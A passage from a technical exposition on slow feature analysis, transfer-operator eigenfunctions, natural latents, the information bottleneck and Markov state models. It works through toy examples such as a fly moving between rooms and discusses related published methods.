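where the angle brackets stand for an average over the recording. The output must have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The second output is the slowest one that is uncorrelated with the first, the third is the slowest one that is uncorrelated with both, and so on.

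Without the constraint on variance, dividing any output by ten would reduce Δ a hundredfold, and the best output would be a constant. The constraint on correlation prevents the second output from repeating the first. The zero-mean constraint is less important. It removes an arbitrary offset and matters mainly in versions of SFA that fix the average of y² instead of the variance. Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, show that dropping the zero-mean constraint in those versions makes the constant output y = 1 come first, with Δ = 0, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. This extra output corresponds to the constant eigenfunction of a transition matrix.

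The function g must also compute its output from the input at a single moment. Otherwise g could make any signal slow by smoothing it, which the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* calls "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness". A stream of independent random numbers, scaled to variance 1, has Δ = 2. If g could use the last 100 of them, the slowest weighted average would have a Δ of about 0.001, even though nothing in the stream lasts more than one step.

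### The algorithm

SFA has four steps.

1. Expand the signal. Choose a family of functions and compute all of them at every moment. With polynomials of degree two, a signal of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, becomes a signal of five: x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².
2. Whiten the result. Subtract the means, then rotate and rescale the expanded signal until it has variance 1 in every direction. Any two perpendicular directions are then uncorrelated.
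3. Subtract each whitened value from the next one.
4. Find the directions in which these differences have the least variance. They are the eigenvectors of the differences' covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the Δ of the corresponding output.

The institute's example is a point that moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola moves slowly up and down. Both coordinates of the point change quickly. The slow quantity is the height of the parabola, x₂ − x₁². No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives this height, but a weighted sum of the five expanded numbers does, so a linear search can find it after the expansion.

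Whitening simplifies the problem because any set of perpendicular directions then meets all the constraints, leaving only a rotation to choose. *What Is the Relation Between SFA and ICA?* (Blaschke, Berkes and colleagues, 2006) notes that the same is true of independent component analysis, which tries to separate a mixture of signals into statistically independent sources. The two methods differ in how they choose the rotation.

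A standard eigenvalue routine finds the exact optimum within the chosen family, so SFA can't get stuck in a local one. But the expansion grows quickly with the number of inputs. With polynomials of degree two, 100 inputs expand to 5,150 numbers, and an image with 38,400 values expands to more than 700 million. Wiskott and Sejnowski avoided this by stacking small SFA modules in a hierarchy, where each module processes the outputs of the ones below. Other researchers replace the fixed expansion with a trained neural network. Contrastive learning is close to a search for slow functions if it trains the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring moments. A slowness term in the training of a sparse autoencoder also favours slow features.

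### From slowness to eigenvalues

If we expand the square in Δ and use the fact that y has variance 1, we get

Δ = ⟨y(t + 1)²⟩ + ⟨y(t)²⟩ − 2⟨y(t)y(t + 1)⟩ = 2 − 2C,

where C is the correlation between successive values of y. Minimising the change is therefore the same as maximising this correlation.

Now suppose that the signal comes from a stationary Markov chain and that y is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. Whatever the present state, the expected next value is λy(t). The average of y(t)y(t + 1) is then λ times the average of y(t)², which is just λ. So C = λ, and

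Δ = 2 − 2λ.

For the fly in the house with two rooms, "which room" has a Δ of 0.002 and "which half of room A" has a Δ of 1.0. We can check the first figure without eigenvalues. The "which room" function jumps between +1 and −1 when the fly changes rooms, which happens with probability 0.0005 per step. Each jump contributes a squared change of 4, so Δ is 0.0005 × 4 = 0.002.

Any other function of the state with mean zero and variance 1 is a mixture of eigenfunctions. If the chain is reversible, the mixture's correlation is a weighted average of their eigenvalues, c₂²λ₂ + c₃²λ₃ + …, with weights that add up to 1, so it cannot exceed λ₂. If the family of functions contains the eigenfunctions, SFA therefore returns them in order, slowest first, without needing a list of states. Their relaxation times follow from Δ.

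The ranking differs only in that SFA puts eigenvalues close to −1 last, although they also belong to slow modes. For the fly that changes rooms at almost every step, "which room" could have an eigenvalue of −0.999 and a Δ of 3.998, close to the maximum of 4. Seabrook and Wiskott similarly write that signals at both extremes of Δ are highly predictable, while most of those in between resemble noise.

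### Estimates from a limited family of functions

In practice the family never contains the exact eigenfunctions. By the weighted average above, the best correlation that SFA can find is then below λ₂, so the relaxation time calculated from it is too short. In *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation*, Klus, Nüske and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that, for reversible processes, the sum of the correlations of any m uncorrelated functions is at most the sum of the m largest eigenvalues. Huisinga and Schmidt's upper bound on staying probabilities is the special case in which the functions are constant on each set.

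The size of the error depends on both the functions and the lag. One can correlate values τ steps apart, rather than successive values, and calculate the relaxation time from their correlation C as −τ/ln C. The table gives the results for the 100-cell corridor, where the true relaxation time is about 4,050 steps.

| Function of the fly's position | Relaxation time from a lag of 1 | Relaxation time from a lag of 1,000 |
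|---|---|---|
| Left or right half | 100 | 2,270 |
| Cell number | 3,370 | 3,850 |
| Slow mode | 4,050 | 4,050 |

The cell number plots as a straight line and the slow mode as half a cosine wave, which are similar enough that the estimate is only 17% too low. Adding the cube of the position to the family would bring it within 1%. "Left or right half" gives a much worse estimate because of repeated crossings near the middle. Longer lags help because they give the fast parts of the mixture time to decay. When persistence is measured through a label with a sharp boundary, such as "about gardening" or "not about gardening", a smoothly varying quantity can look forty times less persistent than it is.

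These estimates are lower bounds only if the averages are exact. With a finite recording, a very large family of functions can fit chance patterns in the data. Wiskott (2003) analyzed the extreme case in which SFA can produce any output at each moment, regardless of the input. The slowest output is then half a cosine wave spanning the whole recording. For a recording of 1,000 steps, its Δ is about 0.00001, which implies a relaxation time of about 200,000 steps, even if the input is pure noise. Klus and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting and point to cross-validation, which tests the functions on data not used to choose them. A first feature that looks like half a cosine wave over the length of the recording is a reason to suspect overfitting.

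### Two relatives of SFA

Researchers in other fields arrived at nearly the same calculation. Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) began as a way to separate mixed signals and is now a standard tool for analysing simulated molecules. It finds the weighted sums of the input that are most correlated with themselves at a chosen lag. With a lag of one step and the usual estimator, it gives the same functions as SFA without its nonlinear expansion.

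Klus and colleagues show how TICA differs from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. In their example, a point stays in one of two clusters for a long time before jumping to the other, while fluctuating widely in a direction unrelated to the clusters. Principal component analysis mostly picks out this fluctuation, whereas TICA uses the order of the observations to find the direction that separates the clusters.

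Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which comes from the study of fluids, finds the matrix that best predicts each snapshot of a flow from the one before. Klus and colleagues prove that this matrix is the transpose of the one in TICA, provided that both use the same data and the basic estimator. The eigenvalues are therefore identical, but the eigenvectors differ. Suppose one sensor records a slow signal plus some noise and a second sensor records only the noise. TICA gives the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the slow signal. DMD gives (1, 0), because the slow signal affects only the first sensor. In a neural network, the TICA vector would be the readout for a slow quantity, and the DMD vector would be the pattern of activation that changes with it. The two can point in quite different directions, so a study should make clear which one it reports.

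Both methods have versions with an expansion step. If the expanded functions are the indicators of a set of boxes (1 inside a box and 0 outside), the calculation reduces to counting moves between boxes, which is how one estimates an ordinary transition matrix.

### The successor representation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, describes each state by where the agent is likely to go from there. Let P be the transition matrix under the agent's present behaviour and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The representation is the matrix

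M = 1 + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …,

in which 1 stands for the identity matrix. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state after starting from another, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying M by the list of rewards gives the value of every state, which is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there.

M has the same eigenfunctions as P, but an eigenvalue λ of P becomes 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99, "which room" gets an eigenvalue of 91 and "which half" an eigenvalue of 2. Slow modes therefore dominate the values. If food in A1 gives a reward of one unit per step, the values of A1, A2, B1 and B2 are 48.7, 46.8, 2.3 and 2.3. An agent that knew only which room it was in could predict its future reward quite well.

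Seabrook and Wiskott prove that SFA leads to the same matrices when its input signal has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. As the recording gets longer, SFA with lag τ approaches the eigenvalue problem for the τ-step transition matrix. A version that sums the correlations at all lags, weighted by γ^τ, approaches the eigenvalue problem for M. Both results need a correction if the chain is irreversible.

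They tested this on an agent that wandered at random for a million steps over a 15 by 10 grid. The slow features were smooth waves across the grid, close to products of cosines. Their correlations fell with the lag as the theory predicts for a reversible chain. For example, one feature had correlations of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.89 at lags of one, two and three steps, close to successive powers of 0.96.

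This experiment confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that SFA can discover a map. Seabrook and Wiskott discuss an objection by George (2024) that an input with one entry per place already tells the learner which places exist. A 2007 simulation by Franzius and colleagues is better evidence on that point. They trained a hierarchical SFA network on images of what a virtual rat saw, each with 38,400 values, and the slow features tracked either the rat's position or the direction of its head.

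### One-way processes

SFA gives the same result whether a recording is played forwards or backwards, because the squared change between two moments is the same in either order. For an irreversible chain, it therefore analyses the average of the chain and its time reversal, which can distort the result in both directions.

SFA can rank a predictable feature below pure noise. This happens with the place in the cycle of the fly that circles through three rooms, where the averaged chain's eigenvalue of −0.485 gives a Δ of 2.97. With a lag of three steps, about one full circuit, the correlation is 0.955 and the calculated relaxation time is the correct 66 steps. Choosing that lag requires knowing the length of the cycle or trying many lags.

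It can also exaggerate how long something lasts. If the state is the record of the last 100 coin tosses, the slowest weighted sum of the tosses has a correlation of 0.9995 with its value one step later. That would imply a relaxation time of about 2,070 steps, about twenty times the length of the record. Plotting the correlation against the lag would expose the error, because at long lags the correlation falls far below the successive powers of 0.9995 that it would follow if it decayed as in the grid.

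Recordings that start far from equilibrium cause a related problem. Klus and colleagues caution that averaging over both directions of time can then bias the largest eigenvalues considerably. For instance, the averaging would treat a recording of an egg breaking as evidence that eggs reassemble. They cite a method that reduces the bias by weighting the observations differently.

### Subgoals and skills

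An agent in a grid world, a simple maze of square cells, can use slow eigenvectors to explore. If a narrow doorway connects two rooms, the slowest eigenvector changes sign at the doorway. An agent that moves at random seldom gets through, so the doorway is a sensible subgoal. Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed finding subgoals this way from the eigenvectors of the successor representation.

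Marlos Machado and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build skills. They reward the agent for each step that increases the value of a chosen eigenvector and train it until it can't increase the value any further. The resulting skill takes the agent from almost anywhere to one end of the maze, and reversing the sign of the eigenvector gives a second skill that leads to the other end. Faster eigenvectors give skills that cover shorter distances. The method needs no reward from the maze itself, so it is useful when rewards are rare.

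The transition matrix depends on both the maze and the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Once an agent has learned to walk straight through the doorway and does so often, it mixes between the rooms faster and the eigenvalue of "which room" falls. The abstraction that helped the agent learn this skill is then less persistent. A world model trained on a skilled agent's behaviour could therefore have different slow modes from one trained on random wandering in the same maze.

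### Slow features and useful features

For the virtual rat, we can calculate when the ranking changes. In the idealised theory, the slowest function of position has a Δ of π²v²/L², where L is the length of the box and v is the rat's typical speed along each wall. The slowest function of head direction has a Δ of ω², where ω is the typical turning speed. If a rat moves at 10 cm per second in a one-metre box, its slowest feature is position when it turns faster than about 18 degrees per second, and head direction when it turns more slowly. The ranking can therefore change even if the box and the rat's eyes stay the same. Similarly, Wiskott and Sejnowski could train the same network to ignore an object's position, size, rotation or contrast, and to a lesser degree its illumination, depending only on how the training objects moved or changed. The network did worse when it had to learn several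 of these invariances at once.

Changing how time is measured can also reorder the features. Keeping only every tenth frame of a recording does not reorder features with positive eigenvalues, because it raises every eigenvalue to the tenth power. But suppose the fly becomes drowsy in room A, so that every move it makes from there is 10,000 times less likely. The sequence of places it visits has the same probabilities as before, yet "which half of room A" now has a relaxation time of about 20,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for "which room". The same problem arises with text, where one could measure time in words, sentences or minutes of reading.

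Several slow features can be functions of the same quantity, because if one function of a quantity is slow, a more rapidly varying function of it is often fairly slow too. In a box more than twice as long as it is wide, the two slowest functions of position are both waves along the length, and both are slower than any function that depends on the rat's position across the width. Counting slow features would overestimate the number of separate abstractions in this case.

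Whitening also removes all information about a signal's size. If a lamp dims by a tenth of a percent over an hour, and the recording is clean enough to show it, SFA ranks the lamp's brightness above everything people do in the room, and it would do the same with a clock on the wall.

How useful a slow feature is depends on what we want to predict. "Which room" was useful to the fly because the food was only in A1. If A1 instead gives a reward of one unit per step and A2 an equal penalty, the values of A1, A2, B1 and B2 are 1.98, −1.98, 0 and 0. "Which room" contributes nothing to these values, although it is still the slowest function in the house.

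## When a slow variable is an approximate natural latent

A decay rate measures how long a distinction lasts, but not whether a second observer would draw the same distinction, and a natural abstraction is by definition one that many learners share. Wentworth and Lorell consider two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If she can be sure, Bob already has the information he needs to understand her concept, even if he has no word for it.

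### Mediation and redundancy

The agents first have to agree on how to split the observations into parts, such as two regions of a gas or one system at two different times. A latent mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value. For instance, the rolls of a loaded die are independent once you know exactly how the die is loaded. A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, as a small patch of a photograph can be enough to tell the colour of a bicycle. A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable region gives almost the same reading, and two distant regions are nearly independent given the temperature.

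Few latents meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a latent Λ and two parts X₁ and X₂, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the parts still share given the latent. The redundancy error for part Xᵢ is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only that part.

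Their central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant. For someone who knows M, X₂ contains no further information about X₁. Since X₁ determines R, X₂ can't contain any further information about R either. But X₂ also determines R, so a person who knows M must already know R. With errors, the same argument gives

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂,

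where ε_med is the mediation error of M, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redundancy errors of R. Wentworth and Lorell use a single bound ε_red for both redundancy errors, so they write the total as ε_med + 2ε_red.

The paper works through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 using the fact that the first batch determines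 its own majority exactly.

A mediator explains everything the parts have in common. A natural latent is a mediator that is also redundant, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore contain the same information. This answers Alice's question if her latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, because hers is then a function of his.

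The converse also holds. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee does not limit how much computation the translation takes. Bob's latent might contain Alice's in a form that is extremely hard to extract, whereas the criteria for a world model in a network require a simple readout. The theorem also requires the two agents to agree on the probabilities of the observations, and many systems have no natural latent for a given pair of parts.

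### The two errors in the fly's house

Wentworth and Lorell briefly mention Markov chains among their informal examples. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some number of steps while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, they expect that component to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. They give no numbers, so the figures below are a new calculation for the two-room house, using the probabilities already given.

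The two parts are the fly's position now and its position τ steps later, and the latent is the room it is in now. The present position determines the room exactly, so its redundancy error is zero. The later position's redundancy error is the entropy of whether the fly is then in a different room, which happens with probability ½ − ½(0.999)^τ. The mediation error arises when the fly is still in the same room and the half of the room it is in now helps predict the half it will be in later.

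| Lag (steps) | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) | Information shared with the start (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.006 | 1.183 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.011 | 1.034 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.025 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| 100 | negligible | 0.276 | 0.724 |
| 1,000 | negligible | 0.900 | 0.100 |

At a lag of one step, knowing only the room leaves out useful information about which half of it the fly is in. At a lag of 1,000 steps, it leaves out nothing useful, but the fly's later position gives little information about where it started. Both errors are below a tenth of a bit from lag 2 to lag 26, so "which room" is a good approximate natural latent at those lags.

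The last column shows the same window as a plateau. The two positions share two bits at lag zero because there are four equally likely states. The shared information falls by almost a bit in the first two steps, then takes another 24 steps to fall from 1.03 to 0.90. It levels off near one bit because the room holds one bit. In this chain, the shared information is exactly 1, minus the redundancy error, plus the mediation error, so it stays near 1 when both errors are small. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for this kind of plateau.

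We can use lag 10 to check the translation theorem. Suppose Bob's latent is the fly's position after five steps. It mediates exactly between the start and the tenth step, because each step of the chain depends only on the fly's current position. The theorem then implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's "which room" to within 0.045 bits. The actual remaining uncertainty is 0.025 bits.

The range of suitable lags ends well before the slow relaxation time of 1,000 steps. After 100 steps the fly is still in its original room 95% of the time, but the 5% chance that it isn't already gives an error of more than a quarter of a bit. In houses with this layout, keeping both errors below a tenth of a bit requires a lag of at least one relaxation time of the fast mode and at most about 2.6% of the relaxation time of the slow one. Such a lag exists only if the slow relaxation time is at least about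 40 times the fast one. For a tolerance of a hundredth of a bit, the ratio has to be at least about 1,200. The fly's house has a ratio of about 690, so no lag meets the stricter tolerance.

The corridor of 100 cells has no such window, because its second-slowest mode lasts a quarter as long as its slowest. If the latent is "left or right half", the mediation error is about 1.1 bits and the redundancy error about 0.2 bits at a lag of 100 steps. At a lag of 1,000 steps, they are about 0.2 and 0.6 bits. The two errors aren't both below a third of a bit at any lag, so this label isn't a good natural latent.

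Errors in bits are easy to misread when the latent has little entropy. If a fly spent 1% of its time in a small cupboard, "is it in the cupboard?" would have an entropy of 0.08 bits, so its redundancy error couldn't exceed 0.08 bits at any lag. A constant latent has no redundancy error. One should therefore compare the redundancy error with the latent's entropy, and check that the mediation error is also small compared with the information the parts share.

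### The information bottleneck

So far we have picked a latent and then tested it. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, start instead from the goal of predicting the future and derive the best summary of the present. An encoder turns the full state Xₜ into a summary Hₜ, possibly with some randomness, and they choose the encoder that minimises

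I(Hₜ; Xₜ) − β I(Hₜ; Xₜ₊τ).

The first term is how much information the summary retains about the present, and the second is how much it provides about the state τ steps later. The number β sets the weight of a bit of prediction relative to a bit of storage. Other researchers had already used this objective, called the information bottleneck, for tasks such as clustering documents.

A full model would also need a rule for moving the summary forward in time and a decoder for turning it back into a state. Schmitt and colleagues show that both can be left for later if accuracy is measured by mutual information. Processing Hₜ cannot add information about the future, so the search for the best encoder can ignore what happens to the summary afterwards.

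If β is below 1, the best summary is empty, because it can't contain more information about the future than about the present. As β rises, the summary stays empty up to a threshold and then starts to depend on the state. Just above that threshold, the best encoder is

p(h | x) = p(h) exp(β λ₂^τ φ₂(x) f(h)) / N(x),

where h is a value of the summary, φ₂ is the slowest eigenfunction apart from the constant one, f depends only on h, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The encoder depends on the state only through φ₂. This is the closest thing to a proof that a learner with very little memory should keep the slowest variable.

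The proof substitutes the spectral expansion into a known formula for the optimal encoder to find which small departure from the empty summary is the first to improve on it as β increases. For a reversible process, a summary that stores a small amount of information about an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ carries λ^(2τ) times that amount about the future. Storing it is better than storing nothing when βλ^(2τ) exceeds 1, so the eigenfunction's threshold is β = λ^(−2τ), which is lowest for the slowest eigenfunction.

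In the fly's house at a lag of 10 steps, "which room" enters the summary at β = 1.02, but "which half" enters only when β reaches about a million. A learner would have to value prediction extremely highly to track the halves. In the corridor at a lag of 100 steps, the first three thresholds are 1.05, 1.22 and 1.56, so allowing slightly more memory adds several modes to the summary.

The theorem assumes that the process is Markovian and in a steady state, and that the part of its spectrum not made up of separate eigenvalues is small enough to ignore, which a little noise usually ensures. The result is exact for reversible processes. For irreversible ones, the proof also assumes that all but the two slowest modes decay much faster, and the second-slowest mode adds a correction that shrinks as the lag grows. The proof covers only the first threshold, but in numerical tests the later modes appeared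 in order at the later thresholds, as an earlier proof had shown for Gaussian variables.

Close to the threshold, the summary is mostly noise and contains very little information about φ₂. Schmitt and colleagues therefore add a step they call distillation, which replaces the random summary with its most likely value for each state. This turns a weak dependence on the slow mode into a definite label or number.

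An exact natural latent provides as much information about the future as it retains about the present, and it captures all the information the two share. No summary can do better on either count, so an exact natural latent solves the bottleneck problem for every β above 1. "Which room" comes close at a lag of 10 steps. It stores one bit about the present, provides 0.955 bits about the future, and misses less than a millionth of a bit of the information they share. Schmitt and colleagues do not discuss natural latents, but the connection to the bottleneck problem follows from the two sets of definitions.

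They also calculate that at long lags, I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊τ) falls in proportion to λ₂^(2τ), twice as fast as the expected value of the slow mode. For the fly, the shared information drops from 0.100 bits at lag 1,000 to 0.013 at lag 2,000, a factor of about e². At shorter lags other modes also contribute, so the amount of shared information can't be calculated from the slowest mode alone. When a simulated particle's single well was just splitting into two, several eigenvalues approached 1 together, and the information shared between present and future peaked.

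### Tests on simulations, videos and bacteria

The simplest test used a particle in a landscape with two large wells, each split into two smaller ones. Schmitt and colleagues fixed the number of values the summary could take and measured how much information it could give about the future. The number of useful values depended on the noise. With strong noise, two values gave about one bit, and more values added almost nothing because the particle hopped between the small wells too often for them to matter. With weak noise, the information rose to about two bits at four values and then levelled off. The transfer operator had two eigenvalues near 1 with strong noise and four with weak noise, including the constant function's eigenvalue in both cases.

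A harder test was a simulated fluid flowing past a disc, which sheds a regular train of swirls behind it. Each snapshot had about 100,000 pixels, too many for an exact calculation, so a neural network minimised an approximation to the bottleneck objective. The slowest eigenfunctions of this flow form a complex pair that describes an oscillation, so the network's summary consisted of two numbers. The summary oscillated at the correct frequency, and its dependence on the velocity field matched the modes from dynamic mode decomposition. This is the best evidence that the theorem still holds for a trained network, because the result could be checked against an independent method.

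The researchers then used two YouTube videos, one of dyed water passing a cylinder and the other a satellite recording of clouds swirling downwind of Guadalupe Island. The network again found the oscillation in both. But the cloud video has only 62 frames and covers less than one full cycle, so overfitting is a risk, as it is with slow feature analysis. The network's sensitivity to different parts of the image did have the symmetry expected of such a flow, which is some evidence that it found more than the passage of time.

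For the last test, the researchers received videos of ten colonies of cyanobacteria without being told what distinguished them. A fluorescent marker showed the state of each cell's daily clock, and a microscope took an image every hour. One image can't show whether a cell is getting brighter or dimmer, so they defined the state as a pair of images three hours apart. They trained the network to predict eight hours ahead. The summary held barely more information about the future when it was allowed more than two numbers.

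The two numbers traced a loop for each colony, and the loops were much larger for colonies whose cells kept time together. The researchers learned only afterwards that the large-loop and small-loop colonies had received different concentrations of theophylline, a drug that altered the production of the clock proteins. They had not trained the network to detect synchronisation, so this is a fair example of a useful abstraction emerging from prediction alone. It doesn't show that the loop was the slowest eigenfunction, which is unknown for these colonies. The position on the loop also isn't a slow variable in the everyday sense, since it goes round about once a day. The lasting differences between colonies are in the loop's size and timing.

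They also compared the method with alternatives on the same videos, including principal component analysis, dynamic mode decomposition and ordinary autoencoders, and judged its output the smoothest and most interpretable. The comparison covers only one dataset, and they expect specialised versions of the other methods to do better in some cases.

### When the timescales overlap

Most methods for simplifying a dynamical system need a gap between slow and fast variables, but climate, ecosystems and disordered materials often have no clear gap. The bottleneck objective doesn't need one, because it ranks summaries by how much information they give about the system at a chosen horizon and measures the gain from each increase in summary size.

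In the corridor at a lag of 100 steps, the fly's exact cell provides about 1.93 bits about its later position. Dividing the corridor into two equal segments captures 0.82 of these bits, and dividing it into four captures 1.45. Comparisons like this let a modeler weigh the information gained from a finer division against the extra memory it needs. However, the resulting summary can be harder to interpret, because at moderate values of β the best encoder usually mixes many eigenfunctions, and the theorem no longer identifies the summary with a single slow mode.

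The right size also depends on what the summary is for. Schmitt and colleagues simulated a driven wave whose motion combines two frequencies, so its state moves over the surface of a doughnut (a torus). Two numbers were enough to hold the available information, because the network could cut the surface open and lay it flat. But whenever the state crossed a cut, it jumped from one edge of the flat map to the other. Three numbers avoided the cuts, and with four, a standard equation-finding method recovered the correct linear laws of motion. The smallest predictive summary was therefore not the one with the simplest laws. Choosing variables purely for their information leaves the form of the laws undecided, which bears on Wentworth's open question about high-level laws.

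A summary can also lack closed laws of its own. For a particle in two wells, the label "left" or "right" omits how close the particle is to the barrier. If the label has just changed, the particle is probably near the barrier and may soon cross back, so knowing the previous label as well as the current one helps to predict the next. Schmitt and colleagues found that this dependence on the past was stronger with four labels than with two. Adding detail can therefore make an abstraction worse at first, and the dependence should vanish only when the labels become very fine.

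Listing the slowest modes can also miss a slow variable when timescales overlap. Suppose six flies live in separate two-room houses, and "which room" has an eigenvalue of 0.999 for five of them and 0.99 for the sixth. Products of slow functions are also slow. For example, whether the first two flies are both in room A or both in room B has an eigenvalue of about 0.998. The five slower room variables and their products make 31 functions, all with eigenvalues above 0.995, so the 31 slowest modes after the constant contain no information about the sixth fly, even though six yes-or-no answers would give every fly's room.

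Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *Score the Algebra, Not the Span*, call this linear masking. They combined eight published benchmarks, two slow and six faster, into a ten-dimensional test system. VAMPnets, neural networks that learn the leading singular functions of the transfer operator, recovered nothing about the six faster components until they had roughly 100 outputs. The information was available, since each component was predictable by itself.

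To fix this, Kozdoba and Mannor score a set of coordinates on everything that can be computed from them, including products and powers. They replace mutual information with a related measure of dependence, the χ² divergence between the joint distribution of present and future summaries and the distribution the two would have if they were independent. Ten coordinates trained on this measure recovered all eight components. They also prove that a little over twice as many coordinates as the system has intrinsic dimensions is always enough, however many slow modes there are, but the proof doesn't construct those coordinates.

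The natural latent conditions share this advantage because they depend only on the information in a latent, not on how one writes it down. A summary that left out the sixth fly would have an obvious mediation error, about 0.72 bits at a lag of 10 steps. The bottleneck objective also counts information, but pressure to compress can still make a learned summary drop modes that matter. *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (Cheng et al., 2026) adds an entropy term to a similar objective to prevent this collapse and keep a variety of modes.

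### Dependence on the observer

All of these measures take the state, the lag and the probabilities as given. Critics of natural abstractions object that an observer has to choose them, so the resulting abstractions may depend as much on the observer as on the world.

In an online exchange with Wentworth, another alignment researcher illustrated the objection with a gas. Pressure is a good summary for creatures that care about large-scale effects, but an agent that cared only about the position of a particular molecule would learn nothing about that position from the pressure, so it would seem to need a different abstraction.

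Wentworth replied that the agent doesn't have that option. Collisions soon make the molecule's position unpredictable, so the best available forecast still depends only on pressure, temperature and volume. Even these don't help with some questions, such as what the tenth significant digit of the molecule's position will be, and the agent then has no use for any abstraction. *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls this approach "territory-first" because it starts from the physical system.

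The other researcher answered that this makes the summary depend on the agent's senses instead of its goals. If the right summary is whatever survives of what an observer can measure, observers with different senses may have different summaries. Wentworth agreed, but he expects the difference to shrink in practice because capable agents build instruments that extend their senses, as people did with thermal cameras. He also argued that general knowledge is useful for many goals. For example, a player who learns a game's winning condition only near the end benefits from tracking anything that might matter.

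His critic found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument, which Wentworth did not provide. Another participant pointed out that an agent with limited resources learns only a small part of what it could learn, and that a new concept may depend on many layers of unfamiliar ones. A reader commenting on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. The example of gas molecules does not answer that objection, because nobody has written down a state or a transition rule for such concepts.

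Mathematics settles only part of this dispute. In the fly's house, renaming the four states leaves the eigenvalues, the plateau and the two errors unchanged. More generally, Kozdoba and Mannor note that any invertible change of description preserves all the dependence between present and future. But an observer with a limited family of functions may still find the slow variable easier to compute in one description than in another.

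A sensor that merges states, by contrast, can hide the slow variable. Suppose an observer can tell whether the fly is in a left half or a right half, but not which room it is in. The sequence of lefts and rights is a Markov chain with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and it carries no information about the room. Nothing this observer can detect lasts more than a step or two, and no amount of data or intelligence would reveal the room without a better sensor. The table lists the effects of other choices.

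| What changes | Relaxation times | Mediation and redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the states, one for one | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A sensor that merges states | May change, and slow modes may vanish | May change |
| The lag | Unchanged if the process is Markovian | Change |
| How often each state occurs at the start | Unchanged | Change |
| The probabilities of moving between states | Change | Change |
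| How the observations are split into parts | Not involved | Change |

The fourth row matters for anything trained on data. If 99% of the recordings start with the fly in room A, the transition matrix doesn't change, but the entropy of the starting room falls to 0.08 bits. A learner penalized for using memory then gains much less by storing the starting room. Some critics use the same reasoning to explain why today's neural networks are similar. The networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made at a human scale, so they might share concepts because they share data, and a network trained on something else might not share them.

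The last row also leaves some freedom in how to choose the parts. Wentworth and Lorell note that with 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, treating every roll as a separate part gives poor error bounds, while two batches of 500 give much better ones. This is because a single roll provides little information about how the die is loaded, while 500 rolls provide a lot. Similarly, a single word may provide little information about a document's topic when a page makes it obvious, so whether "topic" counts as redundant depends on the size of the parts.

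## Tests of the methods on simulated molecules

A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces on every atom in a molecule, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats this millions or billions of times. Chemists search the resulting list of positions for the few slow changes that matter, such as a protein folding. They have used transfer operators for this since about 2000, so molecules provide the longest record of how these methods perform on systems too complicated to solve by hand.

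### Building a Markov state model

The standard tool is the Markov state model, a transition matrix estimated from simulations. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, a collection of separate essays by developers of the method, give the usual recipe:

1. Choose coordinates. Raw positions change whenever the whole molecule drifts or turns, so modellers usually convert them into distances between atoms or angles between bonds.
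2. Reduce the coordinates to a few slow combinations, usually with time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA).
3. Cluster the snapshots into small states, often 100 to 1,000 of them.
4. Choose a lag and count how often the molecule goes from each small state to each other one in that time. Dividing each row of counts by its total gives the transition matrix.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and convert them into relaxation times, which chemists call implied timescales.
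6. Group the small states into a few metastable sets, for example with PCCA+.

The model ignores the molecule's exact position within a small state. This causes little error if that position has little effect on where the molecule is one lag later, so the model's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of lag.

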